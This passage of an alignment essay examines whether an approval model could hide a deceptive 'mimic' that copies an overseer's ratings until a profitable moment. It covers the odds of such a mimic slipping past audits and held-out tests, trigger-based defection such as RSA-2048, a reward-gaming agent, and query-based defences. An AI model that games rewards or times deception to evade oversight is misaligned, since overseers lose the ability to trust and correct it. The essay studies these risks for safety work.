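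Christiano had no proof. Nobody had a precise definition of a daemon, and the parts of it that decide and predict might be too entangled to separate. In an extreme case, the daemon's circuit could be cryptographically obfuscated. A smaller circuit might still exist, but no efficient procedure could find it from the obfuscated one.

He thought the question mattered mainly as practice for more important problems, because almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simplicity. One reason they do is weight sharing, in which a network uses the same parameters in many places. Taylor's example is a large convolutional network, which applies one set of parameters at every position in a grid. Such a network could run Conway's Game of Life, because the game applies one rule to every cell.

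Updating a million cells a thousand times takes a billion calculations. If the network reuses its parameters for every cell and step, training has to find the rule only once. Without weight sharing, training has to set the parameters for each calculation correctly. Taylor reports Christiano's view that networks without weight sharing are probably benign, and compares their structure to a severe penalty on additional computation.

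This reassurance doesn't extend to most current approval models. They are usually transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and transformers use the same parameters at every position in a text. But a standard transformer has separate parameters for each layer and a fixed number of layers, so one pass through it is a short computation compared with the history of a universe.

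### When the smallest circuit has to learn

Even the smallest circuit for a task might produce a mimic if the task requires learning. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) gives the example of classifying an image using training data supplied with it. Arthur might similarly have to predict a new overseer's next rating from a hundred earlier ones. A table with an answer for every possible overseer would be enormous, so the smallest circuit may contain a learning procedure instead. If that procedure searches for simple programs, it could select a mimic of the new overseer.

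Hubinger's proof combines many tasks into one. If the smallest circuit for the combined task has to search for a policy, and this search produces a deceptive policy on one of the tasks, then the circuit behaves deceptively too. The circuit has no wasted gates, but the policy it finds may not be efficient. A commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property specific to deception, so it would also work for other behaviours. The result therefore depends on whether suitable tasks exist.

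Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would search at all, since it might instead contain good rules for each task. The commenter argued that developers use machine learning because they can't write a program that recognises images directly, but such a program would be faster if they had it. Hubinger replied that if a circuit had to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, and there were enough possible functions, following the slope downhill could be faster than looking up a stored answer. The commenter agreed that a lookup table would fail but still expected a collection of specialised rules to beat a general search.

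Hubinger concluded that penalising computation might be part of a solution but can't be all of it. Developers would also need the inner search to prefer efficient programs, and he left open how to arrange this.

A penalty on computation might also work against the faithful model. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) describes Christiano and colleagues' hope that such a penalty would favour the direct translator over the human simulator in the SmartVault problem, because simulating a person means working through that person's whole picture of the world, while a direct translator might just look up the answer. But Arthur needs a model of a person, preferably one who has thought for hours, and that could also take a lot of computation.

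If predicting ten hours of thought takes 3,600 times as much computation as predicting ten seconds, the simplified speed prior adds a penalty of only about 12 bits. Selecting only for the smallest circuit would penalize the longer prediction much more, because any cruder model that matched the recorded ratings would be chosen instead. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* cautions that many arguments in this area lack formal proofs, and that it's unclear how directly they apply to neural networks.

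### A prior that penalises memory

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) penalise memory instead of time. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode. BoMAI tries to maximise only the rewards in the current episode, so influencing the outside world can't help it.

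But BoMAI has to learn this, and it might instead learn that its reward is whatever value the computer's memory contains. It might then try to trick the operator into leaving the room and starting a process that tampers with the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits past episodes as well as the correct one. The same problem arises for Arthur with the hypothesis that approval means whatever Hugh's terminal records.

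To favor the correct belief, Cohen and colleagues give each candidate model ℓ cells of memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior weight includes the factor β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is ¼, a model that needs 20 more cells than its rival starts with about a trillionth of the rival's weight.

A correct model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and update it afterwards. A model in which outside events affect the current reward must track those events and the room at the same time. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model of this kind needs more memory than the true model. They then prove that the probability of BoMAI eventually ceasing to use such models approaches one as β approaches zero.

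The BoMAI paper offers modest evidence for the assumption. It reports that among programs scoring above the median on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, memory use rose with the size of the environment. The theorem also establishes nothing definite about BoMAI's behaviour before it reaches that stage, and BoMAI itself would take far too much computation to build.

The design gives less protection against a mimic. The penalty doesn't apply between episodes, so a program could use that time to simulate another universe and keep only a short list of conclusions for the next episode. Taylor's abstract reasoner might also fit into a small memory.

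### Do trained networks prefer simple functions?

Developers normally train a network by starting with random parameters and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce its errors, rather than choosing a network by counting its gates or memory cells. A large network could fit the same ratings in a vast number of ways, so something in its design or training has to determine which one results.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied this in a system small enough to analyse in detail, in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; revised version in *Nature Communications*, 2025). The networks learned functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are about 3 × 10^38 possible lists.

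In one experiment, researchers gave a ten-layer network random parameters 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how short a standard compression method could make its list of outputs. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones, with a function's probability falling roughly exponentially with its complexity, much as a program's weight in the universal prior falls with its length.

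The researchers then weakened this preference by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. They trained the networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any set of 64 training answers.

| Learner | Preference for simple functions | Result on the other 64 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among functions that fit | None | No better than chance |
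| Network with a wide range of initial parameters | Weaker | Much worse on simple targets than the network below |
| Network with a narrow range | Strong | Good on simple targets |

Both networks did badly when the target was very complex. The weaker preference still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average one. But the number of functions doubles with every bit of complexity, so the complex ones dominate by sheer number unless the probability of each function also halves with each bit.

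These probabilities come from choosing parameters at random, whereas training changes parameters step by step. Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that random choice and training arrive at functions with roughly similar probabilities. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) adds that a preference for simplicity helps only when the data have a simple structure, and probably hurts when the data are closer to random.

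The experiments support one premise of the argument for mimics, that the learner favours simple explanations. But a function can look complex to a compression method even when a short program can produce it. For example, a short program can print a million digits of pi, but an ordinary compression method finds no pattern to exploit in them. The output of a simulated universe could be similar. A preference for compressible lists therefore doesn't show that a network would favour a program that simulates a universe.

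The experiments also identify a function only by its answers, so a mimic and a faithful model that agree on all 128 inputs are the same function. If the mimic differs on one input, it can be described as the faithful model with one answer changed, and specifying which one takes up to seven additional bits. The false rating therefore usually makes the function more complex here, whereas Xu's simulated inhabitants work out when to give it without adding complexity.

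### Can training find a short program?

In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) connects neural networks more closely to Solomonoff induction. SLT is singular learning theory, which analyses learning in networks, and AIT is algorithmic information theory, which includes Solomonoff's work. Bushnaq derives an upper limit on the prediction error of a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are parameter settings of a neural network.

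The standard limit from singular learning theory applies only when new cases come from the same source as the training cases, but Bushnaq's applies even when they don't. This is useful for Arthur, who may consider actions unlike any Hugh has rated. But if Bushnaq's limit restricts the total error as Solomonoff's does, it still allows one disastrous prediction.

Ordinary training is also a less thorough search than Bayesian learning. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a participant called Kaarel gives the example of a network that must learn whether an odd number of certain inputs are 1, without being told which inputs count. Simple linear algebra can identify those inputs, but a network struggles to learn the rule. Bushnaq replies that his view allows for people finding solutions that network training misses.

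Kaarel's example matters here because training may not be able to reach a short mimic even if one exists. Training reduces the error through small changes. A network that had learned half of another universe's laws couldn't use them to predict half of Hugh's ratings, so the early steps towards simulating that universe probably wouldn't reduce the error. Learning about people, however, improves the predictions gradually. A mimic in a trained network would therefore more plausibly develop from abilities the network already uses to predict Hugh.

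### Is playing along simpler than doing the task?

Such a mimic would be an agent that has learned about its own training and predicts Hugh's ratings correctly so that training leaves it in place, then gives a false rating later. Hubinger argues that a sufficiently strong preference for simplicity could produce such agents. Many short programs can pursue simple objectives effectively, and many of them would benefit from passing the selection process. Most simple objectives aren't the one the developers want, so the simplest successful program probably has the wrong one. He adds that this argument doesn't apply straightforwardly to real machine-learning systems.

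The argument has to explain why the mimic would be simpler than a faithful model, given what each must contain:

| Component | Faithful model | Mimic |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how Hugh judges | Yes | Yes |
| A direct instruction to output Hugh's rating | Yes | No, because the mimic works this out |
| An aim of its own | No | Yes |
| A way of choosing ratings by their effects | No | Yes |
| Knowledge of training and later use | No | Yes |

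The mimic leaves out only the direct instruction. If that instruction takes 30 bits, the mimic is shorter only if the components it adds take fewer than 30 bits.

The bits needed to specify the mimic's aim matter less if many different aims would lead an agent to copy Hugh. Suppose there are a million such aims and each takes 20 bits to specify. Together they have about as much weight as a single aim that takes no bits. But the mimic still has to be able to plan and understand its situation, so it has a plausible advantage only if the network already has those abilities for another reason.

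One can't predict much from the number of possible bad aims without also knowing how strongly training favours each of them. In the experiments by Mingard and colleagues, almost all of the 2 × 10^19 functions that fit the training answers would fail on the other half of the inputs. The networks nevertheless found functions that did well when the target was simple.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider a network that learns to imitate a person. A subimitator predicts what the person would do, and a subagent decides whether to pass on the prediction. They argue that training would tend to remove the subagent, because its only useful decision during training is to pass the prediction on, and "a rock could do that". Training should therefore replace the subagent with something that always passes the prediction on, or adapt its parameters to a more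 useful task such as spotting exceptions.

To survive, the subagent would have to stop training from changing its parameters. Cohen and Hutter doubt that it could. Training adjusts a great many parameters in different directions, while the subagent can essentially choose only whether to endorse the prediction. If it declines, the network makes an error and training changes the subagent, but training will probably change it even if it endorses the prediction.

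Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that weight sharing makes this argument less certain, because a network might use the same parameters both to predict the person and to decide whether to cooperate. They still expect the unused ability to fade. Suppose a network learns to identify the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording, and then trains only on pictures. Its ability to recognise artists will deteriorate as training adapts the parameters to pictures. They don't regard this as conclusive, and it works only if the ability to plan has no other use.

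### What would the agent have to believe?

A mimic also needs to believe that its ratings affect the world. Cohen and Hutter doubt that an imitation learner would acquire this belief. They describe a component that directs the network's computation and chooses what to compute next in order to make an accurate prediction. It could have either of two models of its own actions:

- In the simpler model, an action affects only the computation now under way, and nothing after the prediction matters.
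- In the more complex model, an action changes the state of a computer on Earth and can have effects beyond it.

The component might learn a lot about Earth in either case, since it has to predict people. But to choose between actions using the more complex model, it also needs rules for how each action would change that computer. During training, the component has never observed its actions affecting anything outside the computation. Both models fit its experience, so a preference for simplicity favours the one in which it has no reason to influence the world.

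This objection is strong if the network's only evidence is a record of ratings. It is weaker if the network has read detailed descriptions of how developers train and use AI systems, because those descriptions supply much of the more complex model. The network would still have to apply the descriptions to itself and have some aim that they help it pursue.

Cohen and Hutter raise a similar objection to the claim that a network able to predict human planning must contain a dangerous planner. A planning routine needs a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects. If the network uses this routine to predict how a person would obtain some computers, the routine might return a list of emails to send, but nothing in the network has to send them. Similarly, an approval model could predict how a thief would exploit a backup and still not help the thief.

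### Is a safe imitator also a safe judge?

Cohen and Hutter's main argument for the safety of imitation is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow human extinction if they did. A system that took control and allowed extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person. An advanced imitation learner should be good at imitation, so they think it very unlikely to behave like this.

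They then reply to six arguments that it might, including Christiano's argument about simulated civilisations. They repeat Cohen's objection that selecting important worlds directly takes less code than simulating beings who select them. They add that if such beings were the best explanation of an AI's data, people ought to believe the same about their own experiences. Wei Dai and Matolcsi come close to accepting that conclusion in their versions of the argument, so this reply is unlikely to persuade everyone.

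Arthur's approval model predicts the ratings a person gives, so it is also an imitation learner, and the objections to a hidden subagent apply to it too. But the main argument doesn't extend to Arthur as a whole. A perfect imitation of Hugh does what Hugh would do, whereas a perfect model of his approval lets Arthur search for the action Hugh would rate highest. That action might be one that no person would have thought of and that Hugh would be wrong to approve.

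The two systems also respond differently to a small error. Suppose a mimic with 1% of the posterior weight supports a harmful action, while a faithful model with the other 99% rejects it. An imitator that chooses actions in proportion to their predicted probabilities would take the harmful action about 1% of the time. Arthur would never take it if another action scored clearly higher, but if the scores were close, the mimic's 1% could make Arthur take it every time.

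Cohen and Hutter distinguish sharply between imitation and long-term planning. They consider sufficiently capable planning agents a serious danger to humanity and want regulators to treat them differently from imitators. An approval-directed agent has features of both, since it learns its scores by imitation and then chooses the action with the best score. Their argument gives reason to think a mimic inside the approval model is less likely, but not that the whole agent is safe.

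### Why shortcuts are easier to learn

The experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggest a more ordinary way for an approval model to fail. Networks with a strong preference for simplicity most often learned a function simpler than the target. The equivalent error in an approval model would be to replace Hugh's judgement with a cruder rule.

A shortcut can also improve the model's predictions during training. Suppose Hugh compares ten thousand pairs of answers and prefers the longer one 60% of the time. A model that uses only this pattern gains about 0.03 bits per comparison over a coin toss, or about 290 bits in total, which is more than enough to encode a short rule about length. A mimic's aim brings no such gain, because on the recorded cases the mimic does the same thing as a faithful model.

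The shortcut loses this advantage if the network learns why Hugh prefers certain answers. He may like long answers because they tend to be thorough, and a model that recognises thoroughness will predict his ratings better than one that counts words. But if long answers in the record are almost always thorough, the better model will be only slightly more accurate on that record, and training may never produce it. Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't help much. Hugh would need to rate long answers that aren't thorough and short answers that are.

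An approval model may learn some shortcuts before Hugh enters any ratings. Developers often build it from a language model trained on large amounts of text. The language model may therefore already associate certain styles with quality, and a small set of ratings may not correct those associations.

The preference for goblins that OpenAI found in its audit also looks like a shortcut, since a mimic would have had little reason to reveal itself so often over something so trivial. Neither the audit nor the experiments by Mingard and colleagues found a network that copied ratings for a purpose of its own, but they weren't designed to look for one.

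### Does a grader that reasons change this?

A language model that acts as a grader can write out its reasoning before it gives a score, which removes part of the limit on computation. A single pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, but a model that writes a thousand words runs the same parameters more than a thousand times, and each step can use the results of earlier ones. Such a grader is closer to a short program with a long running time. It still couldn't simulate a universe, but it could do the kind of abstract reasoning Taylor describes.

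A reasoning grader may also already have most of the extra components a mimic needs. It has to understand plans to judge them, and if it has read about AI training, it may know how developers use its scores. Its planning ability helps it assess a complicated backup, so training is less likely to remove that ability. Cohen and Hutter's comparison with a rock is therefore less convincing for a reasoning grader than for a small network that learned only from ratings.

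These abilities don't give a grader an aim. It can explain how a false score would mislead Arthur without wanting to mislead him.

A reasoning grader can also go wrong without having any aim. It can misread the instructions, accept a confident but wrong explanation, or learn an elaborate shortcut, such as rewarding answers that discuss their own risks. Researchers have planted aims in language models, which shows that a network can contain one, but not how often training on an overseer's ratings would produce an aim that nobody planted.

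## Can tests of its predictions expose a mimic?

A developer can test an approval model without looking inside it, by comparing its predictions with ratings Hugh enters himself. A mimic fails this test only if it gives a false rating on a case Hugh also rates, so the choice of cases matters more than their number.

### Held-out ratings

The standard test uses held-out data. Suppose Hugh has rated 13,000 actions. The developer trains the model on 10,000 of these ratings and checks its predictions against the other 3,000. A model that only memorised the training ratings does badly on the rest. A model that relies on a shortcut also does badly if the held-out cases include some where the feature it uses doesn't predict Hugh's judgement, such as a backup to an unknown address.

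A mimic passes a test on held-out cases. These cases come from the same routine work as the training cases, so a false rating on one would achieve nothing and might lead the developer to discard the model.

Three thousand correct predictions are good evidence against random errors. A model that erred on one case in a thousand would pass the test without a mistake only about 5% of the time. But this calculation assumes errors are as likely in the test as in use, which may not hold for a mimic, because it errs only when it has something to gain.

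In the discussion below Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Hubinger agreed that developers might be able to work around a program that goes wrong at random, but not one that waits for a particular condition. His example was RSA-2048, a published number that nobody had managed to factor. A program could behave well until it detected that somebody had factored the number. Testers can't produce the factors, so they can't create the situation in which the program would misbehave.

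Kosoy suggested removing the difference between tests and real use. Developers would train a predictor in many artificial worlds drawn from a simplicity prior, and let it decline to predict when unsure. If the real world resembled another draw from the same prior, the predictor couldn't tell it from the artificial ones. After n failure-free runs in artificial worlds, the chance of failure in an equally long real run would be roughly proportional to 1/n. Hubinger replied that a competitive system needs text from the internet, from which it could learn the year and how closely people were watching. Needham and colleagues later reported, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones with accuracy well above chance.

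### Random audits

An audit tests the model on Arthur's real decisions. Before Arthur acts, a random draw selects a fraction p of his proposed actions. Hugh rates these himself, and Arthur carries them out only if Hugh approves. If the draw comes after the model's prediction, a mimic's prediction can't depend on whether Hugh will check the case.

A mimic that has to give k false ratings escapes every audit with a probability of (1 − p)^k:

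| Share of actions audited | One false rating needed | Ten needed | Fifty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

If Arthur proposes 200 actions a day, a 5% audit requires Hugh to rate ten of them. That small effort protects against a mimic that has to copy a database a little at a time, because the mimic will probably fail an audit before it finishes. But a mimic that needs only one false rating still has a 95% chance of avoiding the audit. To catch that one rating with 95% probability, Hugh would have to check 95% of Arthur's actions, which leaves little reason to have an approval model.

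These figures assume that Hugh recognises a bad action when he sees one. If he recognises only 60% of them, a 5% audit works like a 3% audit, and a mimic that needs fifty false ratings goes undetected 22% of the time. He would never catch the backup whose disguise fools any human investigation.

The developer's response to a failed audit also matters. One failure is enough if the developer then shuts Arthur down and investigates. But a learner that only updates its weights needs two disapprovals to overturn the mimic's ten-bit lead, and with a 5% audit, collecting these takes an average of forty false ratings. The subtler mimic that predicts approval with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.4 lasts longer, keeping its lead for about 85 ratings, or 1,700 decisions at this rate of auditing.

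Hugh could also check every action of a dangerous kind, such as any that sends data outside the company. This covers the dangers people have thought of, but the decisive action might be of a kind nobody anticipated.

### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

Alternatively, the learner can ask Hugh to rate the cases where its hypotheses predict different ratings. If one hypothesis is a faithful model, its prediction will differ from a mimic's whenever the mimic's is false, so the learner can ask Hugh before Arthur acts.

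Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm for a system that learns to act as a particular person would. To apply it to Arthur, treat each rating as an action of Hugh's that the system has to imitate. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight.
2. Go down the list and keep each hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything above it. The number α is a threshold that the designer chooses.
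3. Give each possible rating the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to it.
4. If these probabilities add up to less than one, ask Hugh with the remaining probability.
5. Update the weights whenever Hugh answers.

In the earlier two-program example, the mimic starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favor, so the faithful model holds 1/1,025 of the weight. The learner keeps the faithful model only if α is no larger than 1/1,025. If α is 1/1,000, the learner uses only the mimic, so it finds no disagreement and never makes a query.

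Suppose α is 1/102,500, low enough to keep both programs. On routine cases they assign the same probabilities, which add up to one, so the learner doesn't ask Hugh. For the harmful action, the mimic gives approval a probability of 0.99 and the faithful model gives it 0.01. The lower probability is 0.01 for both approval and disapproval, which leaves a 0.98 probability that the learner asks Hugh. With an ordinary weighted average, Arthur would have taken the action.

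After five disapprovals, the mimic's weight falls below the threshold and the learner drops it. The questions then stop, and the faithful model's low prediction remains. Overcoming a ten-bit lead therefore takes about five answers from Hugh, all before Arthur does anything harmful.

A smaller α makes the faithful model more likely to be kept, but it also lets more hypotheses interrupt Arthur. If the mimic led by 100 bits, α would have to be below about 10^(−30), and any hypothesis with that share of the weight could interrupt him.

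### What the theorem guarantees

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis stays in the kept set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. When a person's choices are partly random, even a true hypothesis can lose weight through bad luck, so α needs to be well below w. For w = 1/1,025, the guaranteed probability is only 49% if α is 1/2,000, but it rises to 99% if α is 1/102,500.

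They also limit how often the system asks. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then:

expected value of Σ θₜ³ ≤ |A| × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12)

A finite sum of cubes means the questions must become rarer, but they may never stop. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6 over unlimited time, yet there would be about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and more after that.

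The bound is extremely loose. With two possible ratings and the values above, it comes to about 5 × 10^19, whereas the two-program example needed five questions. Cohen and colleagues call its dependence on α and w disappointing and don't know whether a better bound exists.

While the true hypothesis is in the kept set, the system never gives a rating on its own with a higher probability than Hugh would, so it can't produce a rating that he would certainly never give. But the guarantee weakens over many steps, because a rating can come either from the system or from Hugh's answer to a question. In a single step, this can at most double the rating's probability. Another theorem limits how much the probability of any bad event can grow over a whole run, compared with a run in which Hugh made every choice. With the values above, even for a single step, that limit is below 100% only for events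 with a probability of less than about one in 10^1,600,000, so the theorem gives no usable figure for Arthur.

The results make no assumptions about the environment, which need not restart after a mistake. They assume that the person's behaviour exactly matches one of the hypotheses. The last theorem also requires the world to respond to an action the same way whether the system or the person chose it.

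Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm by having it imitate an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, and the agent chooses each one with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. This gives about half a million hypotheses. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching the agent's usual pattern. In 20 runs with α set to 10^(−14), the algorithm asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so the algorithm needed help with roughly 4% of recommendations. That low rate is encouraging, but none of the hypotheses was a mimic that would imitate the agent until a good moment to deviate.

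### How many questions would mimics cause?

In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described a case in which the algorithm would have to ask about every decision. Suppose there are N hypotheses, only one of them correct, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one unknown decision, all the bad hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction. On each of the others, exactly one bad hypothesis objects to the correct choice. The algorithm can't tell the two kinds of decision apart, so it has to ask N times. If the correct hypothesis has a tiny prior weight, N can be enormous.

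Cohen thought this unrealistic at the start of learning, when each observation rules out a large share of the hypotheses. A period of ordinary ratings would quickly raise the weight of the correct hypothesis. But ordinary ratings don't remove mimics, so the important quantity afterwards is the ratio of the mimics' total weight to the faithful model's.

Cohen pointed out that one question is enough to interrupt a single mimic's false rating, even if the mimic has n times the weight of the truth. More questions may be needed if that weight is spread over many mimics that give their false ratings at different times. If the 1,024-to-1 advantage belonged to 1,024 separate mimics, each as heavy as the faithful model, Hugh might face about a thousand interruptions.

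Christiano expected many mimics. If a mimic is 100 bits shorter than the faithful model, adding arbitrary bits to it produces around 2^100 variants that are still shorter. He wouldn't be surprised by a difference of that size between programs a trillion bits long. Cohen's best guess was that the faithful model would be shorter than any mimic.

They also disagreed about when mimics would stop imitating Hugh. Cohen argued that mimics would tend to choose the same few important moments, so Hugh would have fewer questions to answer. He said that spreading out would help mimics as a group by exhausting Hugh's patience, but that an individual mimic gains nothing by sacrificing itself early. Christiano replied that if everyone expects a question at the most important moment, a slightly less important one becomes more attractive. With a billion capable mimics and a limit of a billion questions, he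 expected people to lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity was worth. Cohen answered that the learner asks because a mimic departs from imitation, so no moment is safe for the mimic, however unimportant. That is true as long as Hugh keeps answering, but the protection ends once a fixed limit on questions is reached.

Kosoy sketched a rule with a better bound for a simplified case in which every hypothesis makes definite predictions. The designer assumes that the mimics' total prior weight is at most ε and that the true hypothesis has weight at least δ. The learner accepts a rating without asking only if every surviving hypothesis predicts it, or if the hypotheses that predict it outweigh those that don't by more than ε. Mimics alone can't produce that margin. The learner asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions.

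A ratio of 1,024 means slightly more than a thousand questions, which one person could answer in a week, while a ratio of 2^100 means about 10^30 questions. Christiano agreed that the sketch settled the question for this simplified case, but he was worried about the ratio itself.

### Why staying close to an imitator isn't enough

Developers often train a policy to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from a base model that imitates people. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is the average evidence the policy's actions give that the policy chose them rather than the base model, usually in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the base model would almost never do something terrible, a policy that stays close to the base model shouldn't do it often either.

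*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that this protection fails when the base model is an ordinary Bayesian imitator. Suppose a person would never wipe the company's archive, but the imitator hasn't seen enough data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator still predicts the person well, since that 1% adds only 0.01 nats to its loss. A policy that wipes the archive every time has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the imitator. It fits within a budget of ten nats, although its divergence from the person is infinite.

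The general proof uses hypotheses that resemble mimics. Each is a program that imitates the person, with added code that switches it to maximising reward once some unprecedented event has happened. Until the event, the original and altered programs make the same predictions, so the data can't change their relative weight. If the switch takes 30 bits of code, the altered programs together have at least about 2^(−30) of the imitator's weight. A policy that makes the same switch therefore stays within about 30 bits, or 21 nats, of the imitator for its entire lifetime.

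More training data hardly helps. It leaves fewer simple unprecedented events, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. A reward-seeking policy can find a tiny possibility that the imitator didn't rule out and act on it every time.

The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher, and Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was a second model's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral was also the base model, and the agent could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats in total over each conversation.

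The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a conversation can fit many empty replies. An agent used most of its budget to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

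| Comparison, judged by GPT-3.5 | Share of pairs in which the less optimised teacher was better |
|---|---|
| Base model against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% |
| Base model against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% |

A budget of ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly stay silent when a student confided in them, so the agent was probably much further from real teachers than from the model of them. Lengthening the conversations with the same total budget didn't reduce the silence, and with 20 nats it made empty replies more frequent.

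The experiment supports the claim that a policy can steer an imitator into a simple pattern that people rarely follow. The researchers found no mimic, and silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward, so the theory's link between simplicity and reward maximisation remains untested. They also discarded one of the seven agents because it hadn't learned to earn enough reward.

The proposed remedy is to use the top-set imitator as the base model. When the true hypothesis is in the kept set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A policy's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so any limit on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the person. In the archive example, the imitator would give wiping the archive a probability of zero, so no policy with a finite limit on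 its divergence could wipe it.

Sometimes the kept hypotheses disagree so much that no action fits the budget, and the policy then has to stop or ask for help. The experiment doesn't include such an imitator because nobody had a practical way to build one.

### Preparing for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies similar caution to an agent that plans for reward. The agent keeps its most probable world models, adding them in order until their total probability reaches β. It then chooses the plan with the highest minimum expected reward across those models. In the 1,024-to-1 case, the agent would keep only the mimic at a β of 0.95, and would add the faithful model once β reached about 0.9991.

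Such an agent avoids anything new, so it also has a mentor. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs, then uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

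Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, one can imagine a world exactly like the real one except that the event ends all reward forever. Past data fit both worlds equally well. If the agent keeps the altered world in its set, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent prefers another plan or defers. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it. Like the argument about imitators, the proof adds an untested exception to a program, but here the exception makes the agent more careful.

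The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w), where β is the share of its belief that the agent keeps, w is the prior weight of the real world's model, and c is the altered world's prior weight as a fraction of w. Suppose w is 1/1,025 and the exception takes 20 bits to describe, so c is 2⁻²⁰. To guarantee a probability of at least 99%, the agent has to keep all but about nine trillionths of its belief.

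The same rule also blocks harmless new actions. Arthur couldn't be the first to use a new archive, because in some plausible world doing so ends all reward, so Hugh would have to use it first. The rule also doesn't protect against harm that has already happened once. The agent can still differ from its mentor in other ways. If the mentor flips a fair coin and heads earns twice as much reward as tails, the agent learns to favour heads.

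### Planning only as far as the hypotheses agree

In a comment on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Kosoy suggested that a system that infers a teacher's values from behaviour could discount any period in which its hypotheses disagree about what the teacher would do. It would learn only what the teacher is trying to achieve before then. Observed mistakes reduce a mimic's weight, so it will probably not diverge from the teacher until late.

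Suppose all the hypotheses agree about Hugh until Friday but disagree about Saturday. The system would learn what Hugh wants in place by Friday, such as working computers and intact data, and would aim for that. These are instrumental goals, which people want mainly for what they make possible later. Kosoy thought it plausible that pursuing them would lead to good behaviour.

Another commenter compared this with KWIK learning ("knows what it knows"), in which a learner declines to answer when it isn't sure. Unlike an audit, discounting doesn't require Hugh to answer a question at the critical moment. But the plan depends on how good Friday's goals are. A system that ignores Saturday has no reason to avoid an action that leaves Friday in order but causes a disaster the next day, unless Hugh's preparations already guard against it. Kosoy offered the idea as a direction for research and didn't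 prove that it works.

### A guardrail that estimates harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider a guardrail that only checks actions. It estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The estimate has to be cautious, because the guardrail may give the true hypothesis only a small share of the weight.

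One of their two rules assumes that all the data come independently from a single unchanging source. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior weight by the probability of harm that hypothesis predicts, then uses the prediction of the hypothesis with the highest product. With enough data, this prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

The other rule does not need the assumption about the data. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm that any hypothesis in the imitator's kept set predicts. If α is below δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds this estimate.

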